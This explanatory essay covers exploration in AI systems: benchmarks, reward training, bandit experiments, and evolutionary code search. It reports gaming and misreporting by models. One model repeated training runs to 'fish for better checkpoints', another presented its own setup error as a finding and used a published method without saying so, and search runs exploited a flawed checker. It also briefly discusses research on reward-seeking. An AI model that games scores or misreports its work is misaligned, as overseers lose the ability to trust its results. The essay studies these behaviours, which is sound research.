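At the launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported 99.9 per cent for an earlier version.

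MindStudio, which makes tools for building AI agents, explains that the earlier version's adapter preserved the model's reasoning between steps. If the later version's adapter did the same, memory may account for much of the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores. A player that forgets how the controls work gains little from having tested them. Similarly, the language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained had its gridworld score collapse when they shortened its memory.

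These scores show that current models can investigate a small unfamiliar world and act on what they find, which the models of 2023 and 2024 struggled to do even in far simpler settings. The games also test perception, reasoning and planning, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better exploration. According to MindStudio, ARC Prize called the earlier result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

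Models have improved quickly at more familiar games too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. But players have written a great deal about the game, so a model can start with good advice instead of discovering everything itself.

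### Research tasks

Researchers have to think of the options as well as choose between them, and may not get a clear result for days. The research group Epoch AI tested how models handle this kind of work by giving them tasks from its own research and grading the results by the standard it expects of its employees.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 65 per cent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. So the two models that did so well in unfamiliar games were less inclined to search widely when nobody had laid out the options.

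*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In an earlier round of the study, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Trying something new had given GPT-6 Astra information, but it drew the wrong conclusion. A second attempt with a larger token allowance would have exposed the error.

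In another Epoch test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

Sol achieved at most 35 per cent of that method's improvement, or 15 per cent after allowing for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In bandit terms, it was pulling the same arm repeatedly and reporting the best result.

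The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, which should have made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra did best by adapting part of the published method, though it didn't say so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several bad results, despite the good published evidence for it. A greedy player abandons the best arm after an unlucky start in much the same way, but Claude Fable 5.1 may have carried out the method incorrectly.

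Epoch's results cover a few tasks and don't show that current models can't find anything new. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two in theoretical physics. Epoch's graders also measured the quality of finished work, not exploration. With a limited budget, starting from an idea that has worked before can be sensible, since each training run uses computing time that could go to another. Repeating a run to get a luckier score uses the same budget, and the researcher learns nothing from it about a better method.

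## What training on reward does to exploration in language models

Developers now train leading language models heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For instance, a program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code through a set of tests. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes training across about a million environments, with the biggest runs using more than 10,000 processors for weeks. He adds that, on balance, this stage now uses more computing power than pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict text.

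A widely used version, GRPO, repeats a short cycle. The model writes several answers to the same problem, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. A checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The program then works out how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

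If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

This process explores through its random draws. An unusual method can earn a reward only if the model happens to try it, so exploration determines which behaviours are evaluated for reward, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out. This differs from in-context exploration, during which the weights stay fixed. Training on reward can affect both kinds of exploration, not necessarily in the same direction.

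### How a common method crowds out a rare one

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem by method A half the time and by method B a tenth of the time. Both methods always work, and the remaining 40 per cent of its answers are wrong. In a simplified version of the training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^c, where

c = 5 × share × (reward − average reward)

and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100 per cent. The number 5 sets the size of the steps. The share appears in the formula because the model produces common answers more often, so training reinforces them more often.

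In the first round the average reward is 0.6, so c is 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B and −1.2 for the wrong answers. This multiplies A's share by 2.7 and B's by only 1.2, and after rescaling B's share is smaller than it was at the start.

| Rounds of training | Method A | Method B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The model's accuracy rises from 60 to 98 per cent, but B's share falls by more than half even though B never produced a wrong answer. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer dynamics".

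Chance can then eliminate B. After five rounds, a group of eight answers contains no B about 70 per cent of the time. If such a group includes a wrong answer, training usually raises A's share and lowers B's. Genetic drift can remove a harmless mutation from a small population in much the same way.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses the term "strategy collapse" for the loss of alternative methods. It derives an equation for RLVR that resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the shares of competing types. In this analysis, training can discourage even a correct method if it is less general than competing methods.

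### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually track this narrowing through entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is:

H = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible tokens)

Researchers average the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the tokens in its answers. A model choosing evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which drops to 0.06 if it picks one of them 99 per cent of the time. Entropy collapse is a fall in the average to nearly zero during training, at which point the model almost always gives the same kind of answer.

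Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy collapsed in every run where they did nothing to prevent it. They trained 11 open models on maths and coding problems for 2,400 steps. On average, the first 200 steps accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance. The first 800 steps, a third of the training, accounted for more than 90 per cent of both.

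A simple curve fitted the relation between a model's performance R and its entropy:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, chosen only for illustration, accuracy is 34 per cent at an entropy of 0.6, 48 per cent at 0.1 and 50 per cent at zero. On this view, the model gains accuracy by losing variety, and it can't improve further once it has no variety left. The ceiling is b − a, and the researchers could estimate it early in a run.

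Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to which choices training rewards. Reinforcing a choice that is already likely lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it, and models mostly earn rewards for choices they were already likely to make. They therefore restricted updates on the tokens where high probability and high advantage went together most strongly. According to nano-verl's *Recipe*, a guide to the code, this improved results over GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

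The curve describes training without intervention, but it doesn't show that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then stalled.

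Entropy also predicted performance poorly. During training on maths alone, as entropy fell, scores on a coding test rose (a correlation of −0.89), but scores on an instruction-following test tended to fall. Most of the other correlations were weak.

The two-method example suggests one reason. Over its five rounds, entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.27, counting each kind of answer as one option. If training had removed the wrong answers and left A and B in their original proportions, entropy would still have fallen to 0.45. Part of the drop therefore comes from the improvement training was meant to bring and part from the loss of a working method, and a single entropy figure can't separate the two.

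Jin and colleagues found that entropy collapse depends strongly on how GRPO limits each update. One update can usually raise a token's probability to at most about 1.2 times its old value, so a token at 80 per cent can gain 16 percentage points, but one at 1 per cent can gain only 0.2. Raising this limit to 1.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Loosening the limit on how far a token's probability can fall made the collapse worse, because training could then push unlikely tokens down further.

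Less varied training data also led to lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000. Models that lost more entropy became more overconfident. Training raised the probabilities they assigned to both their right and wrong answers, and brought those probabilities closer together.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a model loses rare methods, it may do better on one try but gain less from having many. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each try, the chance of success is

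1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the model from the example is tested after training. Both methods work on half the problems, and only B works on the other half, which are unlike any in its training. If the model uses each method as often as it did before, its average scores are as follows.

| Tries per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 51% |
| 10 | 83% | 68% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

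*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of reversal in real models. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models (the versions before this training) when given one try or a few. With enough tries, up to 1,024 in some tests, the base models overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach. But distilled models, which learn from worked solutions written by a stronger model, stayed ahead of their base models however many tries they had. This suggests that they had learned something new.

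Pass@k is useful evidence about narrowing, but less useful for showing what a model can't do. In the example, the trained model trails by 15 points with ten tries but almost catches up when given a hundred, because it still uses method B, though more rarely. With many tries, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer to any given problem. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer reduces this problem.

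It can also be hard to distinguish an improvement in reliability from a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 12 steps and a base model gets each one right a quarter of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 17 million tries, too rarely for any practical test to detect. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve it 28 per cent of the time. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now do something it practically never did before.

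Experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest the loss of variety depends partly on how developers train the model. When they made more updates from each batch of answers, average accuracy on a single try rose by less than 1 percentage point on new maths problems, while average pass@64 fell on both maths and other tasks. The extra training seems to have fitted the model more closely to the problems it had already seen.

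Yue and colleagues studied models from early 2025, before this kind of training reached its present scale. Since then, models such as GPT-6 Astra have helped solve open problems in mathematics, so training as a whole doesn't confine models to solutions that people have already written down. It is still unclear how much RLVR contributed, because leading models also go through pre-training and learn from worked solutions. To separate the contributions, researchers would need to give earlier versions of the same model a very large number of tries at the same problems.

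### Ways to preserve variety

The oldest remedy is the entropy bonus, but its size is hard to set. Jin and colleagues note that a small bonus has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise sharply, so they used one that adjusts itself. Cui and colleagues found that adding a standard bonus didn't work.

A bonus for unpredictability also doesn't distinguish between trying another method and choosing another word. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and that models tend to check and correct themselves when entropy is high. The researchers added a limited entropy term to each token's advantage to favour longer and deeper reasoning. But high entropy can also mean that a model is confused, which is one reason to limit the term.

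Another approach rewards variety only among correct answers. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains models on industrial optimisation problems, which they can tackle with three broad strategies. A correct answer earns a larger bonus if few of the model's other correct answers used the same strategy. Suppose five correct answers use one strategy and a sixth uses another. With a bonus of −ln(share), where share is the fraction of correct answers that use the same strategy, each of the five earns 0.18 and the sixth earns 1.79. Wrong answers earn no bonus. A second bonus works the same way for differences within a strategy.

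A bonus for rare methods directly counteracts the way common methods crowd them out, but somebody has to define what counts as a different strategy. This is manageable when there are three known strategies, but much harder in open-ended research. The bonus also keeps rewarding a rare method even when the common one is better, for example faster.

Developers can instead train on the best of several tries, much as the ReMax objective does for game-playing agents. In effect, the model scores a point if any of its k answers is correct. Nishimori and colleagues note that several recent methods for language models do this, but usually treat the reward as fixed and known, whereas ReMax accounts for uncertainty about it.

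The choice of objective changes which problems matter most. Raising a problem's success rate p by a small amount raises the chance of at least one success in k tries by

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

times that amount. With eight tries, the multiplier is 0.013 for a problem that the model already solves 60 per cent of the time, and 6.9 for one that it solves 2 per cent of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and almost ignores moderately easy ones. That suits a mathematician who can check eight attempted proofs and keep the one that works. It is a poor bargain for someone who needs the first answer to be right.

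Developers can also act before reinforcement learning begins. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports that a model generalises better after training on reward if it first imitates a set of worked solutions chosen for variety. A model that starts with several methods is more likely to produce both successes and failures on a problem, which GRPO needs to learn. The researchers did not count how many distinct methods the model retained after training, though they name this as the direct test of their explanation. They also did not repeat the comparisons with different random starts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

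### Training a model to play bandits

Variety between answers is different from in-context exploration. The UCB rule explores even though its choices have zero entropy given its past results, except perhaps when it breaks ties at random. In the usual training on maths problems, the model writes each of its eight answers without access to the results of the others. It can try an approach and abandon it within one answer, but it can't learn how the result of one answer should guide the next.

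In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandit games of 50 pulls, then tested them in 64 games of 300 pulls. Before each pull, the prompt listed how many times the model had pulled each arm and the arm's average reward.

They compared four kinds of training. In the first, a model imitated 32,000 choices by UCB, each with the calculation written out. The other three used reinforcement learning, each with a different reward: the arm's own reward, a score for how good the chosen arm really was, or a point for making the same choice as UCB. The table shows results for the larger model over 300 pulls. The last column counts games in which a player never chose the best arm again after pull 150.

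| Player | Average reward | Pulls on the best arm | Pulls on the arm that looked best | Games that abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 of 64 |
| Model before this training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 of 64 |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 of 64 |
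| Reward from the arm | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 of 64 |
| Score for the arm's true quality | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 4 of 64 |
| Point for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 of 64 |

All four kinds of training greatly improved the model's reward, and two brought it slightly above UCB's. But the trained models also became greedier. In a given game, they tended to choose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever, as the greedy rule does.

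Chen and colleagues see this as a loss of long-term robustness. The evidence that training changed how the models explore is stronger than the evidence that the change did harm, since the best imitator abandoned the best arm in only three more games than UCB did. The original model was not a good explorer either. It kept pulling arms that looked bad, so it never abandoned the best arm but earned about a quarter less reward than UCB.

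The model rewarded for matching UCB wrote out its reasoning, which shows how it became greedier than its teacher. In 98 per cent of cases it mentioned a formula close to UCB's but with a different bonus for uncertainty:

UCB's bonus: 0.5 × √(ln t / n)
the model's bonus: 0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

Here n is the number of pulls of that arm and t is the total number of pulls. For an arm that has been pulled twice, UCB's bonus grows from 0.70 at pull 50 to 0.84 at pull 300, so UCB eventually tries a neglected arm again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37 until the model pulls that arm again, so the model may never retry an arm that starts badly. When the model departed from its own formula, it chose the arm that looked best more than 86 per cent of the time.

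The training reward helps explain this. Even in the first 50 pulls, UCB chose the arm with the best average 83 per cent of the time, so a model could earn most of its points by always choosing that arm and ignoring the bonus. The researchers conclude that the few examples of exploration are outweighed by the many examples of exploitation. They also noticed that early in training the model wrote the correct formula but made arithmetic mistakes, and that it settled on the greedier version only later.

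The short training games may have contributed too. Giving up on a doubtful arm risks less reward in a game of 50 pulls than in one of 300, and the prompt did not include the number of pulls left, so the model couldn't adjust to a longer game. Lange and Sprekeler's agents were similarly limited because they had learned strategies suited to the lifetimes they trained on.

The training methods also differed in how well their results carried over to new settings. A model trained to imitate UCB in games with rewards of 0 or 1 made basic arithmetic errors when rewards were negative, then didn't use its own calculations. The model rewarded for matching UCB handled negative rewards better. The 3-billion-parameter model failed to improve when its reward depended only on the true quality of the arms it chose, but it did learn from UCB's example.

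An earlier study by Schmied and colleagues (2025) also found that language models were greedy. As Chen and colleagues describe that study, reinforcement learning on bandits improved the models' choices, but less than imitating an expert did. Both studies used rewards from the same short games in which the models had to explore, so early exploration could in principle lead to higher rewards. But the benefit of a single early pull is hard to detect among dozens of noisy rewards.

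Meta-reinforcement learning can make the benefit of exploration clearer by training an agent across several attempts at the same task. Information from one attempt can then improve the agent's later choices, which isn't possible when it is trained on separate answers. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang et al., 2025) trained language agents on the rewards from the whole series of attempts and found that this led them to explore.

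### Whether varied tasks favour exploration

Current models train on far more kinds of task than bandits, and that variety may affect what they learn. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The researchers are concerned about one such strategy, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a reward and does that.

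Training on more varied tasks could favour general habits over task-specific tricks. Suppose a training run makes 10,000 updates, split evenly across its tasks. A trick that works on only one task can benefit from 1,000 updates if there are 10 tasks, but from only 10 if there are 1,000. A habit that helps on every task can benefit from all 10,000 in either case. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

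Exploring could spread for the same reason. Testing an unfamiliar control before relying on it is useful in many games and programs, while knowing what one particular button does helps in only one. This is an inference from the framework, which concerns traits in general and makes no specific prediction about exploration. Whether exploring spreads also depends on what the tasks have in common. If most of them give all the necessary information at the start, or end after one attempt, the habit that works across them is to answer immediately with the method most likely to succeed.

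## Populations of artificial agents and parallel copies of one model

Training on reward can leave a language model favouring one method. But running a trained model costs far less than training it, so developers can set hundreds of copies to work on the same problem, much like a population divided into demes. How widely the copies search depends on whether they approach the problem differently.

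### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand searchers

Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a set of hard problems with one try at each. If every try has an independent 10 per cent chance of solving any given problem, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 65 per cent, the same as for the ten people who climbed separately.

Now suppose that the model always solves the same tenth of the problems and fails on the rest every time, perhaps because it lacks a fact or has learned something false. It then solves 10 per cent of the problems whether it gets ten tries or a thousand. The last column of the table is for a set split equally between the two kinds of problem.

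| Tries per problem | Independent tries | Fully correlated tries | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 38% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% |

A test with one try per problem gives the same score in all three cases, so it can't show how much extra copies would help.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share the same knowledge and mistaken beliefs. Random sampling varies the wording of their answers and sometimes the method, but it rarely produces an idea that the model gives almost no probability. Mutations in separate demes are less limited in this way, because no shared belief about what will work guides them.

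Copies of one model can still take different routes. In *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) gave a public model eight separate attempts at a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Without web search, all eight attempts produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, and the proofs were diverse. But Huang chose a conjecture that an internal OpenAI model had recently disproved. Because every attempt succeeded, the results also can't show whether failures would have had a common cause.

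### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for similarities among models' responses to open-ended writing requests, which have many acceptable answers. They gave 100 requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. Identical responses score 1, and responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

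In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that this measure exaggerates the problem. Two descriptions of the same phone case share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remained. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to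 these requests would be.

The critics also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and sorted 750 answers by what each compared time to. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two clusters. A river appeared in 80 per cent of the answers. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, its share was 85 per cent, so ten answers drawn at random from that group would include at least one other metaphor about 80 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling can therefore find these rare ideas. The critics also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

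*DEI* (2026) proposes running different models side by side, on the grounds that copies of one model differ only through random sampling. The similarity between models limits the benefit, since models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes. But both studies of this similarity measured writing, and models that write similarly won't necessarily make the same mistakes in tasks such as mathematical proofs.

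### Algorithms that keep variety on purpose

Long before language models, researchers had designed searches that keep some solutions because they are different, not because they are good. In novelty search, a candidate's score is

novelty = average distance to its k nearest neighbours among past and present behaviours

Suppose a robot must get round a wall to reach a goal 6 metres away, and three earlier robots stopped against the wall at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 metres. If novelty is the mean distance to the two nearest earlier stopping points (k = 2), a robot that stops at 5.2 metres has a novelty of 0.15, and one that stops at 2 metres has a novelty of 2.95. A search that rewards closeness to the goal keeps the first robot, while novelty search keeps the second, whose descendants may find the way round. However, most new behaviours are useless, and in a large space novelty search can keep finding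 them indefinitely.

Quality-diversity algorithms look for solutions that are both good and different from one another. One of the simplest is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced as an easier alternative to methods such as novelty search with local competition.

1. Choose a few features that describe how solutions differ, such as a robot's height and weight, and divide the possible values into a grid of niches.
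2. Create some random solutions, score them, and put each in the niche that matches its features.
3. Pick a stored solution at random and alter it slightly.
4. Score the new solution and find its niche. If the niche is empty or holds a worse solution, store the new one there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 3.

The two-part design shows why this helps. The hill climber was trapped at 00 because the only way to the best version, 11, led through a worse one. If the feature is the number of parts in state 1, there are three niches. The search starts with 00 and changes one part, producing 01, for example. This design is worse than 00, but its niche is empty, so the algorithm keeps it. From then on, each step has a 1 in 2 chance of picking 01, and changing a part of 01 has a 1 in 2 chance of producing 11. The search therefore finds the best design after five changes on average.

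With a single niche, MAP-Elites would be a hill climber too, so its success depends on the features the designer chooses. It also has to test a great many solutions. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) proposed testing fewer by using what the best solutions have in common. Solutions that behave very differently can have similar underlying designs, so a search can concentrate on the part of the design space where good solutions lie.

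Go-Explore applies the idea of an archive to games. It stores the different situations an agent has reached, picks a promising one, returns the agent there and only then tries new actions. It adds any new situation to the archive. *Go-Explore* (2019) contrasts this with a planning method called FMC, which can circle between the same few states indefinitely because it has no lasting record of where it has been.

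On *Montezuma's Revenge*, FMC scored 5,600 and the RND agents described earlier averaged 8,152. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million. The researchers had to fix the test software because it treated scores above a million as a large penalty. No earlier program had scored high enough to trigger this error. The comparison with RND isn't entirely fair, because some versions of Go-Explore return to a situation by reloading a saved game. Another version learned to return by playing the game, and sometimes deliberately lost a life to get there faster.

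### Evolution with a language model

A language model can supply the variation in an evolutionary search. Random changes to a computer program usually break it, but a model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that make some sense and leave the program able to run. A separate checking program then scores the results, so wrong suggestions do little harm. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this checker to fitness in natural selection.

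*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system of this kind called FunSearch. One task was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points in a grid with three values per dimension such that no three points lie on a line. A fixed program builds the set by adding points in order of priority, and FunSearch evolves the short function that assigns the priorities.

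The system keeps its functions on separate islands, much like demes. At each step it picks an island, draws two functions from it and shows them to the model, the worse one first. The model writes the next function in the series, the checker scores it, and the system adds it to the same island if it is valid. Every four hours the system clears the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest, then restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

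FunSearch also protects variety within islands. It groups functions that get the same scores on every test, picks a group and then picks a function from it, so a group isn't more likely to be picked because it contains many near-copies of one function.

In 4 of 140 experiments, each using about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. At that rate, ten experiments would have a 25 per cent chance of finding it at least once, and 24 would have a 50 per cent chance. The islands within each experiment therefore didn't remove the need for fresh starts.

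*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, describes a successor that uses stronger models, edits whole programs and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its archive combines islands with a version of MAP-Elites. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system by May 2026 to design the company's next AI chips.

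### What the population contributes

AlphaEvolve's developers removed its parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one version, the model received the same starting program at every step, so it could never build on its own improvements. This version did clearly worse on both problems they tried. The test shows that accumulating improvements helps, but a single line of descent would also accumulate them, so it doesn't show whether keeping several lines helps.

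*CodeEvolve* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. On the task of packing 32 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. In further tests, MAP-Elites and the pattern of migration between islands were both important for surpassing AlphaEvolve. Versions that showed the model only a program's ancestors never surpassed it, but some that showed the model two or three other programs did. This suggests that the model benefited from combining different lineages, as people did in the route-planning experiment.

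Simpler methods can do nearly as well, though. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 of model use. The first was plain repeated sampling, in which the model writes many programs without seeing earlier ones. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the best, and did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six.

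Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual comparisons, but their other finding doesn't depend on which method was best. On one problem, where lower was better, every method improved the known figure from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. The methods had all been searching the same narrower class of solutions, so more variety among them could not have produced the larger gain.

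Developers must also decide whether to use a budget for more runs or longer ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On one task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps.

The best method could also change with the number of runs. These are the average best scores, multiplied by 1,000, for planning cheap data transfers between computing centres.

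| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 53% |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 14% |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 6% |

AdaEvolve was the best choice for a single run, but its runs ended with such similar scores that repeating them added little. EvoX's runs varied much more, so the best of 40 was far better than a typical one.

More runs also make a search more likely to produce a solution that exploits a flaw in the checker. On a scheduling task, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced solutions that scheduled one transaction out of 100, skipped the rest and still passed. This gave a score more than four times any earlier result. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of finding such a trick, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 40 runs will find one, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring solution will then keep the trick.

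Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined the complete records of 121 runs, each 100 steps long (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). The winning program typically had only four to six ancestors between it and the starting program, and most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to it. Exploration normally produces some dead ends, but much of the work was repetition. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. An archive of programs, unlike Go-Explore's archive of situations, evidently doesn't stop a model from returning to ideas it has dropped. Most of the models' edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

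### Crowding and inheritance among learning agents

Designers added the islands or archives in the systems described so far. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues (2018) instead tried to produce exploration through population pressure. Each subpopulation of agents grew when its members earned more reward on average, as Thomas Malthus thought human populations grew with income.

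This can push agents into new territory. Suppose a patch of food yields 12 units a day, shared equally, and an agent that searches elsewhere finds 3. With three agents at the patch, each gets 4, so training favours staying. Their success makes the group grow, and once six agents share the patch, each gets only 2, so training begins to favour searching elsewhere. No agent gives up reward for information, because crowding has made the familiar patch the worse option.

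Leibo and colleagues report that this pressure drove agents to situations and strategies they could not otherwise have reached. The method was also better suited than self-play, in which agents train against copies of themselves, to settings where agents could gain by specialising. The mechanism needs a resource that crowding uses up. When a thousand copies of a language model work separately on one proof, a copy that takes the obvious approach doesn't make it less rewarding for the others, unless a designer adds a penalty for duplicating work.

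Agents can also build on what earlier agents learned. Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, studied two forms of this. In one, the agents' weights stay fixed and each generation learns from the previous one through what it observes. In the other, each generation is a round of training, and skills accumulate in the weights. In both, improvements accumulated over generations when training balanced learning from others with learning alone.

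A rough calculation shows why the balance matters. If each generation keeps a share r of what the last one knew and discovers d new things, its knowledge eventually settles at

d / (1 − r)

If each generation keeps half of what the previous one knew and discovers two new things, the number of things known settles at 4. If each generation spends more effort on copying, and so keeps 90 per cent but discovers only one new thing, the number settles at 10. But if every generation copies perfectly and discovers nothing, none ever knows more than the first did.

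### How large agent teams divide the work

The largest agent teams with published accounts have mostly divided a problem into parts instead of having every agent attempt the whole. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of agents translated the known proof into a language that a computer can check, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days.

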